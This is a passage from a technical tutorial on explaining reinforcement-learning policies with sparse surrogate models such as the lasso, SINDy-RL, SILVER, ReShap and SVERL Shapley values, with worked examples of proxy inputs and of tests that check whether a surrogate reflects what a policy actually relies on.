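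The policy with the unread warning light does depend on one weighted sum. Its value difference jumps from −1 to 1 at the average distance, so c is 2φ(0), or about 0.80. However, the light violates the condition on averages. At any given distance, the light is either always off or always on, so its average is a step function of distance instead of a straight line.

With the light coded as 1 and −1, its lasso coefficient is 1 − λ, which leaves a residual of λ times the light. The residual's covariance with distance is 0.80λ, below the λ needed for distance to enter the model, so the lasso selected only the light.

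The light can enter the surrogate first even if it doesn't switch at exactly the same point as the policy. If it comes on 0.2 standard deviations above that point (40 centimetres if distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres), the light and the policy disagree in about 8% of states. The light alone still explains about 73% of the variance in the policy's output, so it enters first. Least squares on both standardised inputs gives coefficients of 0.59 for the light and 0.33 for distance. Distance enters first only when the gap exceeds about 0.28 standard deviations.

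Warning lights and alarms often turn on when another measurement crosses a threshold, so this situation may be common. An analyst should find out which flags the system computes from other inputs before interpreting the flags' coefficients.

A more flexible formula doesn't solve the problem. Adding powers of distance up to the fifth raises the share of variance that distance reproduces from 64% to only about 79%, while the light still reproduces all of it. A policy that reads only the light would give the same output in every recorded state. Distinguishing the two policies requires states in which the light doesn't match the distance, such as shuffled ones.

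### What richer formulas can represent

The examples without a misleading proxy are easier to repair. The table shows how much of the variance different surrogates can reproduce when the inputs are independent and normally distributed:

| Surrogate | Square, t² | Product, x₁x₂ | Step in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Polynomial up to degree two | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Sum of one curve per input | 100% | 0% | up to 100% |
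| One split, with a linear formula on each side | 88% | 64% | 100% |

### Polynomial terms

The lasso can fit a curved formula if the analyst adds squares and products as extra columns. With 50 inputs, there are 50 linear terms, 50 squares and 1,225 products, for a total of 1,325. Including terms up to degree three raises the total to 23,425. A simulator can supply enough queries to fit that many columns, but many of the columns will be correlated, and readers will find the results harder to interpret.

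Much of the correlation between an input and its square arises because the input is not centred. For example, a normally distributed input with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with its square. The lasso may then select the square even when the policy's response is nearly linear.

Product terms can be worse. Suppose a policy's value difference is x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and each has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The product x₁x₂ has a correlation of 0.69 with each input. These correlations sum to 1.38, above the irrepresentable condition's limit of 1, and the lasso admits the product first. A reader would conclude that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, although the policy only adds them.

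Subtracting each input's mean before forming squares and products removes their correlations with the original inputs, but does not fully remove them when the inputs are skewed. For example, if an input follows an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, the centred input still has a correlation of 0.71 with its square. Standardising only the finished columns does not change their correlations.

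The lasso now selects terms rather than inputs, so an input counts as selected if any term containing it has a nonzero coefficient. Ranking the inputs is harder. In AlphaPortfolio, the leading measure changed when the lasso could also select squared terms.

### Sparse additive models

A *sparse additive model* replaces each input's straight line with a curve:

y ≈ β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The analyst can build each curve from several columns, such as short line segments covering different parts of the input's range, and use the group lasso to keep or drop the whole curve. With six columns per input, 50 inputs need only 300 columns. The result is easy to read because each selected input has one graph. For the policy that brakes in heat and cold, the graph would be an arch.

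This model cannot represent products. For the vehicle that can drive in reverse, the average value difference at any obstacle position is zero, because forward and backward driving cancel. The best curve for each input is a flat line, so the model omits both inputs.

Flexible curves don't prevent the wrong choice in the warning light example either. Suppose distance has six standardised, uncorrelated columns that can reproduce the step exactly. The group lasso multiplies the penalty on distance by √6, so distance can enter only when λ falls below 1/√6, or about 0.41. The light has one column, so it enters first, when λ falls below 1. After that, the remaining error is always too small for distance to enter. The larger penalty prevents large groups from entering by chance, but here it also favours the light, which the policy doesn't use, over the distance measurement that determines it.

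### Trees with linear leaves

A tree can split the states into groups and fit a separate linear formula in each final group, or leaf. For the vehicle with the value difference x₁x₂, one split at zero speed already helps. The best linear formula is 0.80x₁ when the vehicle drives forwards and −0.80x₁ when it reverses. Together they reproduce 64% of the variance, and further splits on speed would reproduce more.

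The software has to compare the linear formulas on the two sides to find that split. An ordinary regression tree predicts a constant in each leaf and chooses the split that most reduces the error. The average value difference is zero on both sides of any split on speed, so splitting on speed would not reduce such a tree's error.

In 2018, Liu, Schulte and colleagues proposed linear model U-trees, an early example that Saulières lists among decision-tree surrogates. They trained the tree to reproduce a deep network's action values, with a linear formula in each leaf. A tree trained on those values would include the original robot's battery charge in every leaf. An analyst who wants to know what the policy relies on could fit the same kind of tree to the value difference instead.

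An input can matter in such a tree by defining a split or by having a nonzero coefficient in a leaf, so the list of selected inputs must include both. If a policy switches at a certain distance, one split on distance describes it fully, and every leaf coefficient is zero. In the warning light example, splits on the light and on distance fit equally well. The software may choose either, which is a modest improvement over always choosing the light.

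### Separate fits by region

An analyst who already knows where a policy's behaviour changes can choose the regions directly. For the drone that uses altitude only near the ground, fitting one lasso to low flight and another to cruising would give two short formulas that are easier to check than one complicated formula.

We can expect this to work for many networks because they often use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as the same units are active, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. For normally distributed inputs, a global linear surrogate gives the average of the pieces' slopes, weighted by how often each piece applies. There are usually far too many pieces to list, but neighbouring pieces may be similar enough to share a formula.

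Fitting a separate model in each region has drawbacks similar to those of a tree. Each region has fewer recorded states, and an input that hardly varies within a region gets a small coefficient there if the inputs are standardised over the whole recording. Choosing regions by an input the policy doesn't read can also mislead. For example, if an analyst splits the warning light recording by the light, the models for the two regions have different constants, which makes the light seem decisive.

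### SINDy-RL

Polynomial terms are one example of a *dictionary*, a list of candidate functions from which a fitting method builds a formula. Researchers in fluid dynamics and physics use a dictionary method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) to find equations of motion from data. Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning*, applied it to trained neural policies, among other things. Their procedure for a policy has five steps:

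1. Simulate the policy's behaviour with a learned model of the environment, and add some noise to the states.
2. Query the network's average action in each state.
3. Calculate every dictionary function in each state.
4. Fit a ridge regression, remove the terms with small coefficients and refit, repeating as needed.
5. Do this for many random subsets of the data and the dictionary, and combine the coefficients.

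Step 4 replaces the lasso's penalty with a direct cutoff on the size of the coefficients. As with the penalty, the analyst has to choose how strict to make it.

In one task, the policy swings a pole upright by moving a cart. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes a degree-three polynomial with at most 55 coefficients, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters. Their typical total rewards differed by about 1%. When the researchers trained a network for too long and it became unstable near the upright position, a polynomial fitted to it remained stable and had a median total reward about 20% higher than the network's.

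Another task, Pinball, is to reduce the drag on three cylinders in a flowing fluid. The surrogate was a degree-two polynomial with 66 terms, while the network had over 5,000 parameters. The surrogate earned more reward than the network, even in flow conditions absent from both models' training. This is useful to an engineer who wants a small controller but, as with the Q*bert students, a higher score means the surrogate is acting differently from the network.

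The method did poorly with a single rotating cylinder. The network reduced drag by 8.7% and the surrogate by only 3.7%. The network had learned to rotate the cylinder as hard as possible in one direction or the other, switching between the two across a very thin band of states. A smooth polynomial can't switch that abruptly, so the surrogate applied weak control over too wide a band. This is the same problem as in the step example, here in a policy with just two inputs. A tree, or a surrogate that predicts only the direction of rotation, would probably suit this policy better.

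### Small formulas that are not sparse

These results don't show that the method can find the inputs a policy relies on. Zolman and colleagues report in the 2024 version that the policy surrogates were not sparse, although the fitting method encouraged sparsity. The formulas are small mainly because the dictionaries were small. A polynomial of degree three in the cart's five observed inputs has exactly 55 terms besides the constant, and a complete polynomial of degree two in ten inputs has exactly 66, including the constant.

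A likely reason is how the researchers chose the settings. On the cart task, they picked the cutoff and ridge penalty that gave the lowest error on held-out data. As with cross-validation for the lasso, this tends to keep nearly every term because the network's average action has no noise. Averaging the coefficients over 20 fits also tends to keep terms, since a term disappears from the average only if every fit drops it.

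Polynomial surrogates are also hard to fit when the observation is large. A complete polynomial of degree two would have 2,556 terms for the 70 sensor measurements in the Pinball task, and 51,040 for the 318 measurements on an aircraft wing. Zolman and colleagues therefore compressed the measurements into ten combined inputs for Pinball and two for the wing, using the patterns that account for most of the variation. This makes the fit manageable, but each combined input is a weighted sum of all the sensors, so an engineer can't tell from a term in the polynomial which sensor the policy depends on.

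Dictionary terms can also duplicate one another. The cart's observation includes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle θ, and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 in every state. In the learned equation for the cart's next speed, Zolman and colleagues found that the applied force u contributes

0.063u + 0.032·cos²θ·u + 0.030·sin²θ·u

The effect of the force hardly depends on the pole's angle, even though two of the three terms contain the angle. Replacing sin²θ with 1 − cos²θ shows this by reducing the expression to 0.093u + 0.002·cos²θ·u. This equation describes the cart, not the policy, but a policy surrogate with the same dictionary could mislead in the same way. The best protection is to check the dictionary for such identities before fitting.

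The method did produce a sparse formula for a simpler target. A simulated swimming robot earns reward for the forward speed of its body, which is not among its eight inputs. Zolman and colleagues fitted the reward with a dictionary of 16 terms, consisting of the inputs and their squares, and three remained:

0.917vₓ − 0.086θ₁² + 0.141vₓ²

Here vₓ is the forward speed of the robot's front segment and θ₁ is the orientation of its body. The formula predicted the reward well enough to train a good policy, but it uses the front segment's speed as a proxy for the body's speed, which determines the reward.

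## Testing the surrogate against the policy

A formula can predict well with the wrong inputs, as the swimming robot's reward formula did. Good predictions are nevertheless what analysts usually check. They measure a surrogate's fidelity in three ways:

- **R²** is the share of the target's variance that the surrogate reproduces, or 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance.
- **Agreement** is the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action.
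- **Return** is the total reward the surrogate earns when it controls the system in the policy's place.

If the inputs are jointly normal and the value difference averages zero, agreement depends only on the correlation r between the surrogate and the true value difference. It equals 1 − arccos(r)/π, which gives these results for some of the earlier surrogates:

| Policy | Surrogate | R² | Agreement | Selected inputs |
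|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.7d − 0.2v | 86% | 94% | Correct |
| Robot | 0.4d | 51% | 85% | Speed missing |
| Delivery robot | 1.2 × average speed | 72% | 82% | Only a proxy |
| Policy with an unread warning light | Light | 100% | 100% | Only a proxy |

The last surrogate has perfect scores even though its only input is the light, which the policy never reads. (These scores come from direct comparison because the light is not normally distributed.) Comparing returns would not reveal the mistake either, because as long as the light works, a robot steered by the surrogate would take the same actions and earn the same reward as one steered by the original policy.

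Agreement also needs a baseline. The robot whose value difference is 2 + d − 0.5v goes in about 96% of states, so a surrogate that always predicts "go" agrees with it in about 96% of states without using any inputs.

### SILVER and ReShap

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue that Shapley values for single states do not let a user predict what a policy will do in other states. Their method, SILVER, turns those values into a formula for the whole policy. It calculates each input's Shapley value in each state and groups states with similar values, one group per action. It then finds points on the boundary between two groups, maps them back to the original inputs and fits a linear formula to them.

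Li and colleagues tested SILVER with three training algorithms on two classic control tasks and report that the simple policies preserved the original performance. One task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole.

With more than two actions, a state can lie close to several groups at once, so its position no longer shows which action the policy would take. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, solved this by running the policy at each boundary point to get its action. However, their version still used very few points. In the game MsPacman, the nine actions form 36 pairs, which gave 36 boundary points for formulas with 16 inputs.

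*ReShap* drops the boundary points and fits its surrogates to every state the policy visits, labelled with the policy's actions. It uses Shapley values only to describe the inputs' contributions. The experiments cover two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently. In the Atari games, a network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, so even a correct list of inputs would not show which objects on the screen matter. LunarLander has eight physical inputs, including position, speed and angle.

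For each task, the researchers trained policies with three algorithms, called DQN, PPO and A2C, and recorded 1,000 episodes. They then let decision trees, logistic regressions and linear regressions play in the policies' place. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the policy's:

| Task | Algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
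| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

The table omits A2C for the Atari games because those policies took the same action in every recorded state. In MsPacman, the A2C policy took action 8 in all 173,506 states. Any surrogate fitted to those records will match the policy perfectly by always outputting 8, whichever inputs it has available, so the runs provide no evidence about which surrogate is better or which inputs matter.

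ReShap also includes a study in which 50 people used a decision tree to work out an action in four MsPacman states. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action. The study measures whether people can read the surrogate, but not whether the surrogate describes the policy.

### When agreement and return diverge

On LunarLander with DQN, the tree matched the policy's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the policy's return. Logistic regression matched the action in fewer states, 73.0%, but earned 198.4% of the policy's return. Agreement counts all mistakes equally, even though a wrong engine command just before landing can greatly reduce the return. VIPER's weights address this problem. Mistakes also take the spacecraft into states that the policy rarely visited, where the surrogate had little training data.

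ReShap treats return as the primary measure and agreement as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a replacement controller. But when the surrogate is meant to explain the original policy, a return of 198.4% is a warning, as the Q*bert students' high scores were. An engineer who wanted to know why the original policy landed badly could draw the wrong conclusion from such a surrogate.

The percentages also depend on how well the original policy performed. ReShap describes the DQN and A2C agents on LunarLander as weaker than the PPO agent. If a policy's return is small, a modest change in points is a large percentage change, which probably explains some of the extreme figures for DQN.

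### How ReShap coded the actions

ReShap fitted linear regression to the action's number, so the regression's poor results are not good evidence against linear surrogates. In LunarLander, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. The regression predicts a number such as 2.02, and rounding gives the action.

This coding treats the main engine as halfway between left and right. In a state where the policy is equally likely to fire the left or right engine, the regression predicts 2, which fires the main engine. Renumbering the engines would produce a different surrogate for the same policy. ReShap acknowledges that the approach is ill-posed, and RoadRunner's 18 actions make the problem worse.

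Logistic regression, like linear regression, uses weighted sums of the inputs, but it has a separate sum for each action and doesn't depend on how the actions are numbered. On LunarLander with PPO, it earned 99.1% of the policy's return, while linear regression earned −258.1%. The numbering is therefore a more likely cause of linear regression's failure than the linear form. The problem disappears with two actions, since 0 and 1 only mark which one the policy chose.

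Coding actions as numbers can also hide an input that the policy depends on. ReShap reports that vertical speed had the largest Shapley values for all three LunarLander policies. Its coefficient is −2.69 in the linear formula for PPO but −0.0293 in the formula for DQN, the smallest in magnitude of the eight. Suppose a policy fires the main engine (action 2) when falling fast and otherwise alternates evenly between the left (1) and right (3) engines. The average action number is 2 at every speed, so vertical speed gets a coefficient of zero even though it determines when the main engine fires.

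This may have happened with DQN, but the Shapley values don't prove it, because ReShap uses conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to an input the policy doesn't use if it is correlated with one the policy does use. Changing the vertical speed in recorded states and querying the policy again would test this directly.

Even where the coding is harmless, surrogates that perform similarly can have different formulas. In CartPole, SILVER and ReShap performed comparably, but SILVER's formula for PPO gives the pole's angle and angular speed equal coefficients, while ReShap's gives the angle a coefficient 6.5 times as large as the angular speed's. The formulas may describe separately trained policies, so the methods didn't necessarily cause the difference.

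### Altering one input at a time

An analyst can test reliance on the policy itself:

1. Take a set of recorded states that played no part in fitting the surrogate.
2. In each state, replace one input with its value from another recorded state, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Query the policy before and after, and count the changed actions.

Both selected and unselected inputs need this test. At λ = 0.9, the delivery robot's surrogate selects average speed and sets the coefficients for distance and grip to zero. Altering average speed changes none of the policy's actions, so average speed is a proxy. Altering either distance or grip changes a third of the actions. The surrogate therefore misses both inputs that the policy uses.

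If replacing an input's value changes a deterministic policy's action even once, the policy relies on that input. A stochastic policy can choose different actions in the same state, so the analyst should compare its action probabilities instead. The replacement values should also be plausible alongside the other inputs.

Finding no changed actions is weaker evidence. If none of 1,000 independently drawn states produces a change, the true rate is probably below about 0.3% (the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of states). Consecutive states are not independent, so a recording of 1,000 steps gives a looser limit. A rare input such as the bumper switch needs states chosen to test it.

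Changing inputs one at a time can also miss redundancy. Suppose a policy brakes when at least two of three distance sensors report an obstacle. If the sensors always agree in the recording, changing one never changes the action, but changing two together does. Strongly correlated inputs therefore need to be tested as a group as well as individually.

An analyst can record how much the difference in value between actions shifts, as well as how many actions change, because the count doesn't measure how important the changes are. The size of the shift separates an input that changes the action only when the options are nearly tied from one that reverses clear decisions.

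### Fresh recordings and planted inputs

Refitting the surrogate tests the selection procedure more than the policy. The analyst records new episodes with different random seeds, fits the same lasso to each recording and compares the selected inputs. The policy must stay the same, because training it again with a new seed produces a different policy, which may rely on different inputs.

Like stability selection, refitting the surrogate on new episodes from the same surroundings can reveal inputs that were selected by chance, but not a proxy that stays correlated with the inputs the policy uses. Episodes from different surroundings are more informative. If the delivery robot moves to a building where average speed is correlated with distance and grip at only 0.3, the lasso at λ = 0.9 selects distance and grip and drops average speed. The policy hasn't changed, so the original selection must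 have depended on the correlations in the first building.

An analyst can also plant an input whose true effect is known, for example by adding a column to the recording that the policy never received. For the delivery robot, a column equal to 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus noise, scaled to a variance of 1, has the same correlations with distance and grip as average speed does. At λ = 0.9 the lasso selects this column too. The policy can't have used it, so the procedure picks up proxies at this λ. A column of pure noise would be a much easier test, and passing it would be little evidence that the procedure handles correlated inputs correctly.

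The analyst can also plant a known effect in the outputs. For the original robot, adding 0.3t to every recorded value difference makes the outputs depend on temperature. The lasso misses this effect at λ = 0.4 and gives temperature a coefficient of 0.1 at λ = 0.2. Repeating the test with effects of different sizes shows the smallest one the surrogate can detect. The planted effect should resemble the kind the analyst is concerned about, because a procedure that finds a linear effect may still miss a threshold or a product of two inputs.

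### Retraining without an input

Removing an input, training a new policy and comparing the returns shows what a good policy would need, not what the original policy relies on. Hooker and Mentch's retrained models have the same limitation. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) similarly note in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that a policy trained on fewer inputs solves a different optimisation problem, so it may not act as the original would if some of its inputs were unknown.

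For example, *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (Drudi, Mollura and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 20,496 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis. The method sorts patients into 750 clusters by their measurements, then learns which of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give in each cluster. The reward is 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

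They trained policies on different sets of inputs, 250 times each, and estimated each policy's value from the records. The best scores were:

| Policy | Best estimated value |
|---|---|
| Six cardiorespiratory inputs | 97.26 |
| All 48 inputs | 90.40 |
| No laboratory inputs (22 inputs) | 91.06 |
| Six inputs that contributed least to the data's main pattern of variation | 90.96 |
| Never treat | 92.88 |
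| Treat at random | 82.62 |
| Clinicians | 53.34 |

The six cardiorespiratory inputs were heart rate, two blood pressures, an index of shock, blood oxygen and mechanical ventilation. Drudi and colleagues conclude that these inputs carry critical information for treatment. The comparison with the six least prominent inputs supports this conclusion, because it shows that the improvement doesn't come entirely from using fewer inputs.

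The 48-input policy can still rely on the 42 inputs that the six-input policy lacks, such as laboratory values, even though the six-input policy scored slightly higher. The 48-input policy assigns a patient to a cluster by the distance between lists of measurements, so a large enough change in a laboratory value can move the patient to another cluster and change the treatment. The two policies also withheld treatment at different rates, 15% of the time for the 48-input policy and 12% for the six-input policy.

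The scores need caution, because a policy of never treating anyone scores higher than the 48-input policy. The estimator gives more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the policy being tested, and patients who received neither treatment may have been less ill in ways that the clusters did not capture. Taking the best of 250 runs also favours lucky estimates. For all but one of the learned policies, the lower 95% limit on the estimated value was negative in more than half of the runs. Drudi and colleagues say that such estimates can't guarantee an improvement over clinical practice.

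### Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Analysts can also check a surrogate with Shapley values, provided they choose the right version. Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework uses Shapley values to explain three quantities in a given state: the probability of an action (*behaviour*), the return the policy obtains (*outcome*), and an estimate of that return (*prediction*).

Each calculation starts by working out the quantity when the policy or the observer knows only some inputs, C:

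- For behaviour, SVERL averages the probability of the action over the states the policy visits that share the known values.
- For a prediction, it averages the estimated return over the same states.
- For an outcome, it calculates the return if the policy acts on those averaged probabilities in this one state and follows its usual rule everywhere else.

The Shapley value then averages the change over every order in which the inputs could become known. For example, the robot goes when d = 0.5, v = 0.4 and b = 2. If the inputs are normally distributed, the probability of going is 0.50 when nothing is known, 0.84 when only distance is known, 0.42 when only speed is known and 1 when both are known. Distance therefore contributes the average of 0.84 − 0.50 and 1 − 0.42, which is 0.46.

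If the action values are accurate, the full results are:

| Input | Behaviour (probability of going) | Outcome (return) | Prediction (state value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Distance | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Speed | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Battery dominates the prediction but contributes nothing to the outcome, because SVERL counts only effects on return that come from choosing a different action. The expected return from going is just 0.3 higher than from braking, so distance and speed together contribute half of that gap, 0.15, to the outcome. To check a surrogate for reliance, the analyst should use the behaviour column.

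These numbers are unambiguous because the robot's inputs are independent. When inputs are correlated, different versions of the Shapley value can give different results, and SVERL mainly uses the conditional version. Suppose a Pong policy's output equals the height of the opponent's paddle, which has a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's height. If the heights are jointly normal and both are one standard deviation above average, conditional Shapley values split the credit almost equally, giving the paddle 0.502 and the ball 0.498. The lasso would tend to pick one of the two, and neither result establishes which object the policy uses.

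The framework also allows the interventional version, which it calls marginal and which is the better choice for testing reliance.

Shapley values are also difficult to calculate exactly because the calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL to reduce this computation. To explain behaviour, FastSVERL trains one network to estimate the action probabilities when some inputs are hidden and another to predict the Shapley values from those estimates.

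The tests used versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a small version with 8 inputs and 53 states, where exact answers were available, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. In versions with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as inputs were added. Replacing the first network with single random samples halved the total training time on the small version.

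Beechey and Şimşek could not check the accuracy of the larger versions, because exact values were infeasible to compute. The second network's training error only measures how well it reproduces what the first network implies, so it can be low even if both are wrong. In one state of the largest game, unused rows of the board received almost no credit, which is encouraging but is only one example. By comparison, altering each of 30 inputs in 1,000 states takes 30,000 queries and no training. This directly tests the policy's reliance on each input, though it gives less detail about how inputs combine.

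### Checking the robot's surrogate

A short check can combine these tests:

1. Measure R² and agreement on fresh on-policy states, and report how often the policy takes its most common action.
2. Alter every input in those states, whether the surrogate selected it or not, and count the changed actions.
3. Alter groups of strongly correlated inputs together.
4. Refit the surrogate on new episodes, including some from different surroundings.
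5. Plant an effect of the smallest size that would matter and see whether the surrogate finds it.

Suppose an analyst wants to know why the original robot brakes but fits the lasso to Q(go) at λ = 0.4. The surrogate is 10 + 2.6b + 0.2d, so the analyst reports battery and distance. This surrogate and a matching one for Q(brake) each have an R² of about 96%. Choosing the action with the higher predicted value agrees with the robot in 85% of states, well above the 50% agreement from always predicting "go".

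Step 2 reveals the mistake. The table shows the expected number of changed actions when the replacement values come from other recorded states and the inputs are normally distributed:

| Input | Coefficient in the Q(go) surrogate | Changed actions per 1,000 states | Coefficient in the value-difference surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 0.2 | 436 | 0.6 |
| Speed | 0 | 205 | −0.1 |
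| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input with the largest coefficient never changes the action, but an input with a coefficient of zero changes it in a fifth of states. Step 3 adds nothing here because the inputs are independent. Step 4 would not reveal the mistake, because battery affects Q(go) and the lasso would select it in every recording.

Step 5 can catch it. If the analyst adds 0.25t to Q(go) and subtracts 0.25t from Q(brake), temperature affects the choice as strongly as speed does. The surrogate for Q(go) still omits temperature, because 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.4. A surrogate for the value difference, where the planted effect is 0.5t, gives temperature a coefficient of 0.1. Without the planted effect, that surrogate selects distance and speed, the same two inputs that change the robot's action in step 2.
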